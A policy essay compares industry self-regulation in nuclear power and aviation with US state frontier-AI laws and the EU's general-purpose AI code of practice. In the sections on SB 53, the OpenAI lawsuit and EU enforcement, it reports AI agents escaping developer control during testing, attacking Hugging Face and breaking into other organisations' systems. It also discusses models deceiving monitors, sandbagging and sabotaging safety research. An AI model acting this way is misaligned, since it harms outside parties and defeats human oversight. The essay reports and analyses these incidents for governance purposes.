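Safety improved a great deal while this system was in place. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit. It is hard to say how much it deserves, because the NRC also rewrote its rules after Three Mile Island and placed its own inspectors at the plants. Every company joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Unplanned shutdowns also cost companies money, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

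INPO had advantages that few other industry bodies have. It had only a few dozen member companies, and most were local monopolies whose prices the states set, so they lost little by helping each other. Each also knew that a meltdown at one plant could close all the others, which is why Rees called them hostages of each other.

Even so, both sets of inspectors missed one of the most serious problems since Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel in one place, leaving only a thin inner lining. NRC staff had suspected cracks the previous autumn and prepared an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The commission had the legal power to issue the order, but let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general found that it made that decision largely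 to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

INPO's frankness also depends on secrecy. Companies tell it about mistakes because it keeps their reports confidential, much as Braithwaite proposed for drug companies' compliance reports. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports that a campaign group had requested. The public therefore cannot easily check whether the industry's inspectors are strict and has to rely on the NRC to do so.

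### Boeing's delegated certification

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the safety rules for aircraft itself but let Boeing employees confirm that a design met them. Boeing paid these employees, but they were supposed to act for the FAA when they did this work. The FAA has delegated some of this work for decades because it has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft.

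Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each crash, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. During development, Boeing had greatly increased how far the software could move the tail, but did not fully explain the change to the FAA engineers responsible for certification.

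The transport department's inspector general reported that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016, and that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it. The panel noted that about 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing organisation of some 1,500 people.

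The strongest criticism came from a House of Representatives committee, whose September 2020 report described "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who acted for the agency. In 2013, for instance, Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an older system because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training, and an employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected.

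A committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system of delegation was sound and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it. This is a reasonable view, given that airline travel had become extremely safe under that system. But the committee was defending delegation in general, while the other reports described an agency that had delegated so much that it no longer knew what to ask. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve Boeing's representatives individually and prohibited the company from interfering with them.

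The most troubling part is that the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying between the crashes. After the first one, its staff estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency could have grounded the aircraft on its own motion, but instead it told pilots how to respond to the fault while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, when most other major aviation authorities had already done so.

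Boeing seems to have put its compliance staff under the kind of pressure that worried Braithwaite's early readers. The case is not quite a test of his proposal, because the FAA's arrangement had nothing as strong as the criminal penalty he wanted for compliance directors who kept quiet. But even with an honest report, the FAA would have needed someone who understood the software well enough to act on it.

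### From reactors and aircraft to AI

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) take a more hopeful view of aviation and nuclear power. They argue that groups of companies were key to making both industries safer, and that similar groups could apply AI developers' expertise and resources to new risks. Their advice is for both national regulators and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the largest AI developers set up.

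Their evidence is case histories, regulatory documents and accident statistics from two industries where, by their own account, voluntary initiatives worked. Studying successful bodies can show how they operate, but not how often such bodies succeed. Responsible Care and the Responsibility Deal give much less reason for hope. The two industries they studied also each had a regulator that could stop a company from operating.

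The argument about expertise carries over best to AI. AI developers know far more about their models than any government does, and a body like INPO could let engineers from one company examine another's safeguards. The conditions that made INPO work are harder to reproduce. Leading AI developers are few, as nuclear companies were, but they compete fiercely for customers and staff, and knowledge of a rival's model could be worth a lot of money. A disaster at one developer might bring strict rules for all, though the companies may not believe this as firmly as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island.

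Measuring whether a code works is a bigger difficulty. Thousands of factories report their emissions each year, so researchers can detect even a modest improvement. Suppose instead that ten AI developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a good code would halve it. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would be about 36 per cent without the code and 60 per cent with it. Five such years would raise an observer's confidence that the code worked, rather than did nothing, from 50 per cent to only about 62 per cent. A single catastrophe could also do more harm than decades of good results would make up for.

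Nuclear power and aviation partly solved this problem by counting smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns and near misses, and sharing the lessons. AI developers could do the same with failed safeguards or attempts by a model to evade its controls. But the Frontier Model Forum says the field is in the early stages of building ways to share such information. Researchers would also need to show that these smaller events predict large ones. After Three Mile Island, engineers could trace how a stuck valve and a confused operator led to a meltdown, but there has not yet been an AI catastrophe to trace. A developer could therefore report fewer and fewer small failures without anyone knowing whether a large one had become less likely.

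## How far do US state laws enforce AI developers' own safety frameworks?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and put it into practice. None of the three laws requires an official to approve the framework first. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is the model for the other two. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will add annual audits from 2028.

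### What California requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, but only a "large" frontier developer, with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, has to publish a framework. A smaller company does not, even if its model is very capable. In the act's findings (*California SB 53*, 2025), the California Legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law.

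The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

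A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the protections the company applies when a model reaches them
- its use of outside assessors
- its security against theft of unreleased models
- the dangers of using a model inside the company before releasing it.

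The act doesn't set the thresholds or specify the protections. A company with a weak approach to all ten subjects can comply by describing that approach accurately and following it.

The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, but nobody has to approve the justification. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

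Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow and excludes many of the near misses that regulators of aircraft and reactors would want to study. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

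Only the Attorney General can sue for breaches of these duties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) notes in part. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A campaign group or a rival can complain about a breach but can't sue for the penalty.

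California's act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and they can sue if the company punishes them for going to the authorities. Braithwaite went further and proposed making it a crime for compliance directors to keep quiet.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act closely follows California's law, with a few important differences. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. New York also puts a new office in its Department of Financial Services in charge of supervising developers, with the power to make rules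 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office and the state's Attorney General will each enforce parts of the act (Davis Polk, *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*). Large developers will pay assessments to fund the supervision.

New York will have a few officials whose regular job is to read frameworks, which could matter more than the shorter deadline. California's emergency office receives reports but has no standing role in judging frameworks. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final act left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

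Illinois went further on audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the United States. Auditors must have suitable expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, and the state's emergency management agency may publish a list of compliant developers, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that a company must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years.

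An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which outsiders can't easily tell from a published document. But a compliance audit only compares the company's conduct with what its framework requires, so a company can pass by following a framework that requires little. The developer also hires the auditor. Although the law bars financial conflicts, an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient.

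### Can any official reject a weak framework?

In Braithwaite's scheme, companies write their own rules, the government approves them, compliance is monitored, and violations are punished. The Australian and American regulators described earlier also have some power to get inadequate rules replaced. The three state laws include only some of these steps.

| Step | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
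|---|---|---|---|
| The firm writes its own rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An official approves them | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Someone monitors compliance | The firm's own reports; protected whistleblowers | The firm's own reports; a dedicated state office | The firm's own reports; yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| The state punishes breaches | Up to $1 million per violation | Civil penalties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
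| An official can replace inadequate rules | **Missing** | **No express power**; the reach of the office's rule-making is untested | **Missing** |

No official in these states may reject a framework for being too weak. California's Attorney General could sue a company that published no framework, or whose framework left out one of the ten required subjects. ACMA and eSafety, by contrast, could refuse an industry's draft code because its safeguards were inadequate, and both did.

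New York is the least certain case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the financial regulator's rule-making authority as broad. The new office could probably use it to demand more detail, but if it tried to set minimum thresholds or safeguards, a developer would have a good argument that the act leaves those choices to the company. The law firm also warns that the New York and California laws could conflict with President Trump's executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Because the office's power is untested and the federal government is looking for state laws to challenge, the office may well interpret that power narrowly.

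These laws are therefore management-based regulation, like the oil-spill rules, rather than enforced self-regulation. Illinois adds an auditor, similar to the engineer who certified the oil companies' plans, but the auditor starts work after the framework is in use.

The California legislature's findings state an intent to create more transparency and add that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Judging by these findings, the missing steps are a deliberate choice.

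### How a developer can lower its own bar

SB 53 holds a developer only to its own framework, which the developer can change. A company that finds a safeguard too expensive can delete it, publish the revised framework within 30 days and cite the cost as its reason. The Attorney General could argue that the old version still applied to models released before the revision was published. For later models, the company would have no duty to provide the safeguard.

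Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a change of this kind in February 2026, though not necessarily to a document that SB 53 covers. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective on 24 February, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company promised instead to publish more, through roadmaps of planned safety work and regular reports on risk.

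Anthropic's reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its rivals continued. If the more careful developers pause and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace of development. This is the free-rider problem from the models of voluntary agreements, and the argument is serious when any one developer could cause the danger.

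Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told TIME that he liked the emphasis on open reporting but worried that, without a fixed point at which development would stop, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. A more basic objection is that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage is greatest when rivals are close. If every leading developer makes its restraint depend on what the others do, none of them has promised to stop in a close race. Anthropic may be right that its pledge was a poor way to deal with this, but then someone other than the developers has to set the stopping point, and no state law does.

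The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document in which it classifies dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A company that used such a clause would still be following its framework, so it might lower its safeguards without amending the document.

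Companies can also change their frameworks to strengthen them. In August 2026 Axios reported, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company would revise its rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded to the attack by promising stronger controls on agents and more isolated places to test them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A law that slowed every amendment would have delayed improvements like these, and Braithwaite counted quick changes among the main benefits of company-written rules. Under the present laws, OpenAI needed no more permission to strengthen its rules than to weaken them. A legislature could let a company tighten its framework at once but require notice before loosening it, though this would be difficult because many changes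 do some of each, as Anthropic's did.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also leave its framework unchanged and dispute what it means. In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

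OpenAI denied any breach. It said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that this model did not have that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

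Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before releasing a model.

That last argument is the strongest, because a company that interprets its own rule once the rule becomes inconvenient has every reason to pick the reading that lets it go ahead, even if it is acting honestly. It is less clear that OpenAI broke the law. If the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant, there was no breach. If it changed the meaning, OpenAI could argue that it published the change and its reasons with the model, but the Attorney General could reply that SB 53 requires a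 modified framework, not a note in another document.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the complaint remains an allegation. Braithwaite's missing step, official approval of the framework, would have helped, because an official could have asked what the clause meant before it affected any model. Approval would not catch every ambiguity, and an official in 2025 might not have known enough to notice this one. But the company would at least have had to agree on the clause's meaning with someone who did not profit from the release.

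### The Attorney General's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He had already opened a formal investigation and then subpoenaed the company as part of a wider inquiry, which the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes.

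The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 seems to have been written to punish this kind of breach, but the state brought its two claims, for unfair competition and public nuisance, under older and more general laws. Unfair competition covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice, so SB 53 might still play a part in that claim.

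The older laws have a clear advantage because they let the state ask for more than a fine. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The fines are small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. With two named defendants, it would take 200 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one. A nuisance claim also doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. If the state can show that unsafe testing endangers the public, the company can't defend itself by saying its framework permitted the tests.

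No court has ruled on the allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit seemed to single the company out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. This is a weak defence if the allegations are true, but it does point to a limit of the case. A court can order OpenAI to test its models more safely, but it can't write a rule for other developers, who would have to guess from the judgment what the law requires of them.

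The complaint also suggests that the state learned little through SB 53's reporting duties and still had to ask OpenAI for much of what it wanted to know. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 separate attacks on outsiders. A loss of control is reportable as such only if someone is hurt, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report most of these cases. The state says that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. An Illinois-style auditor with access to the company's records might have learned about such incidents sooner, but only if the audit covered them.

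### Do penalties teach developers to promise less?

Supporters of publication can cite both disputes. The Midas Project could compare GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's framework because the framework was public. Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled people depends on the assurances the company had given. Journalists, employees, customers and prosecutors can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, and a company that weakens its framework has to do so publicly. Publication may also make managers think about dangers they had ignored, as the American pollution-planning laws probably did.

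On the opposite reading, a law that punishes only broken promises raises the cost of making them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is considering a promise not to release a model until a safeguard is ready. The promise would attract customers and staff worth $4 million to the company. There is a 20 per cent chance that the safeguard will be late, in which case waiting for it would cost $50 million. Assume also that the state detects every breach and that the fine is the only cost of being caught.

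With a fine of $1 million, the company makes the promise and breaks it if the safeguard is late, because the fine costs it only $200,000 on average. With a fine of $30 million, the average cost is $6 million, which is more than the promise is worth to the company, so it makes no promise. With a fine of $60 million, the company would keep a promise if it made one, because waiting for the safeguard would be cheaper than paying the fine. But waiting costs $10 million on average, which is also more than the promise is worth, so the company again makes no promise. It would make and keep the promise under this fine only if the promise were worth more than $10 million to it.

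If the law itself required the safeguard, any fine above $50 million would make the company wait, whatever it had promised. Higher penalties therefore work much better with a minimum standard than alone. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan he thought California's minimum standard was low because it only requires a company to adopt a voluntary plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

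There is some evidence that developers separate their voluntary promises from their legally enforceable ones. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the act's requirements and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that might go beyond them. It is therefore doubtful that the Attorney General could have enforced the pledge to pause while it existed. He could have argued that the policy was also a framework, because SB 53 defines the term broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. But a company that wants to limit its liability has a reason to keep the binding document short and put its more ambitious commitments in another.

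There is little reason to blame SB 53 for the end of that pledge. Anthropic changed its policy less than two months after the act took effect, but it cited competition as the reason, and OpenAI had made some of its own commitments conditional on its rivals' behaviour before the act existed. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also too small to worry companies of this size. The California suit could have more effect on what developers are willing to write, because it treats public safety assurances as possible deception and seeks the profits as well as a fine. A cautious lawyer at another developer might respond by recommending better safeguards or the less expensive option of vaguer assurances.

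## Is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI co-regulation?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts legal duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. A code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties through its AI Office. This is closer to co-regulation than the American state laws, because a public body assesses the code and can act against a company whose own safety rules are too weak. But independent experts wrote the code, not an industry body, and developers don't need approval for the frameworks they write under it.

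Article 53 gives all developers of such models duties on technical documentation, copyright and a public summary of training data. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

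### How Article 56 works

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and helps others to draw up codes of practice. It may invite developers and national authorities to take part, and campaign groups, academics and other businesses may support the work. The article doesn't specify who should write the codes, but it required them to be ready by 2 May 2025.

A public body then assesses whether the code adequately covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. At first the AI Office did this jointly with the AI Board, whose members represent the EU's governments. Since July 2026 the Commission has decided alone, after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. It must publish its assessment and regularly evaluate whether the code is achieving its objectives, though the Act does not define "regularly".

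The original Act also let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of national officials votes. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed this option. The reason given in its preamble is that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, under which a company that followed a code would be assumed to have complied with the law.

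As a fallback, paragraph 9 of *Article 56* lets the Commission impose its own common rules if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. These rules also need an implementing act, so national governments can block them. As in Australian telecommunications, the regulator can write the rules only after the code has failed.

It is unclear whether the Commission still has this power now that it has accepted a code. If the date of 2 August 2025 applies to both conditions, the Commission lost the power when it found the code adequate. Otherwise, it could impose common rules whenever a later assessment found the code inadequate. The duty to keep evaluating the code supports the second reading, since evaluations would achieve little if the Commission could not act on them. Lawmakers did not settle the question in 2026, although the Act's separate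 power to replace an inadequate code on labelling AI-generated content has no such date.

The code's drafters delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, 69 days late and 23 days before the developers' duties began. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, the Commission and the Board endorsed it on 1 August. The Commission had much less time than Australia's eSafety Commissioner took to reach her first decision, and a stronger reason to approve the code, because refusing would have left companies with new duties and no code to explain them.

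### Who held the pen?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, according to the Commission's announcement (reposted in Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). The AI Office had appointed the experts as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each.

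The AI Office organised the drafting of the code and then helped judge the result, so "industry-drafted" is the wrong label. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, by contrast, judged texts that others had written. The AI Office's role in the drafting probably produced a stricter first draft than an industry association would have written, but it made the approval less independent, because the Office would have found it embarrassing to reject a text that its own appointees had spent most of a year writing.

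Developers could still influence the text. In April 2025 two groups that track lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the largest developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far fewer chances to be heard. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft made it optional to assess some dangers, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. Meta, which develops the Llama and Muse models, complained that the final code went well beyond what the Act required.

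Complaints from both sides don't show that the result was balanced. Some special access was reasonable, since only a few companies had ever tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and the drafters needed to know what was practical. But the critics' point is serious, because the code was voluntary and its drafters had to consider what the companies would sign. In the bargaining models, an industry in that position can obtain a weaker code. The developers' leverage was limited, however, because a company that refused to sign would still be bound by Articles 53 and 55.

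The EU's method most resembles Delia Rickard's proposal for Australia, which also put a general duty behind codes that the industry did not write.

### A common code and a framework for each developer

The code has three chapters. Two of them, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few companies whose models have systemic risk, and it works in two layers.

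In the upper layer, every signatory accepts the same commitments. Each must assess four dangers: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and develop or release a model only if the risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well.

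In the lower layer, each company writes its own safety framework, which explains how it will carry out these commitments. The company chooses the tests, thresholds and safeguards. It must review the framework at least once a year and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting or updating it. For each model, the company also sends the AI Office a report with the results of its risk assessment.

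Unlike California's law, the common layer requires a company to stop when the risk is too high. But each company decides what level is too high, so two signatories could set very different limits for the same danger and both follow the code, at least until the AI Office objected.

The AI Office receives the frameworks but does not have to approve them, so the lower layer is management-based regulation. Following a weak framework is enough to comply in California, but in the EU, Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks whatever their frameworks contain. A company that deleted a necessary safeguard could therefore break EU law even if it had updated its framework correctly.

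The companies that signed the code have also formed a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply it consistently. A developer can ask the taskforce what an ambiguous clause means before releasing a model, which might have prevented the argument over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. But the taskforce also brings regulators and companies together regularly without the public-interest groups that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to include.

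### What a signature is worth

A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it meets its legal duties. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies get if they prove compliance in other ways. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account the commitments a company made under the code.

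The certainty is incomplete because the code gives no presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for official European technical standards. But the 2026 amendment's preamble states that developers "should be able to rely" on a code judged adequate, which is hard to reconcile with that limit. In theory, the Commission could fine a company that had followed the code exactly, but it would have to explain why it had called the code adequate. Signing the code is therefore likely to work as a partial safe harbour in practice, even though it isn't one in law.

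A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" by explaining to the Commission how its own measures satisfy each duty. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such a developer may also receive more requests for information and access. Since developers can't avoid the duties by refusing to sign, much of the free-rider problem is removed.

According to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), 26 companies were among the first to sign, and Meta had announced it would not. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories.

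| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Which companies signed the code matters more than how many, because the safety chapter applies to few of them. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted that chapter. xAI accepted only that chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. No major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, has signed the code.

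### How the Commission can intervene

Articles 89 to 93 and Article 101 of the AI Act give the Commission powers over individual developers. It can use most of these powers without receiving a complaint.

| Article | Ground | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | None required | The AI Office monitors compliance; businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer |
| 90 | The scientific panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or thinks that a model meets the test for systemic risk | The panel sends a "qualified alert", and the AI Office considers whether to act |
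| 91 | The Commission needs information to assess compliance | It requests documents and answers |
| 92 | The information is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigation | The Commission or its experts evaluate the model |
| 93 | Action is necessary and appropriate | The Commission requests compliance, safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| 101 | A company intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request or refuses access | The Commission imposes a fine |

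The Commission can ask for information without suspecting a breach, but it must meet further conditions before evaluating a model. It can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a violation.

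Detailed procedures for evaluations and fines came into force on 10 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can demand the same access as the company's own staff to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it. They can also make the company switch off logs that would show what they were testing, presumably to stop it preparing the model for particular questions. Outside experts must be independent, and the Commission checks, among other things, whether they had a contract with any developer in the previous twelve months.

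A company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in a case that may lead to a fine. But in an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens a case. To do so, it must make a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious harm to health, safety or other public interests. Speed matters for AI because a company can release a model to millions of people in a day.

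When the panel sends the AI Office a qualified alert, the office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts*. The panel can't tell the office what to decide, but the short deadline makes it harder to leave a warning unanswered. Neither FERC nor ACMA has to respond to an outside body within a fixed time before using its own-motion powers.

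The quality of the alerts will depend on the panel's knowledge. The Commission had appointed 60 experts by June 2026. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) criticised the selection rules, under which 80 per cent of the members (48 people) must come from the EU or four neighbouring countries, and each member state normally has at least one. Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had someone with enough experience of frontier models. His doubt was reasonable, as most of the companies developing these models are American or Chinese. But a dozen members who can test a frontier model would be enough if the others were willing to listen to them.

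Each of these powers applies to one developer at a time, and none lets the Commission amend the code. If every signatory followed a commitment that turned out to be too weak, the Commission could demand better safeguards from each company under Article 55, press for a new version of the code, or try to impose common rules, though its power to do so is uncertain.

### The first months of enforcement

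The Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, less than a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported the Friday before that Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

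TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. She said that about 10 companies received the security questions and about 20 received the other questions, although Mondaq puts the second figure at more than 30.

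It is not entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq describes them as legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in the Act, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is false or misleading. But Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so a developer would take a considerable risk by ignoring one.

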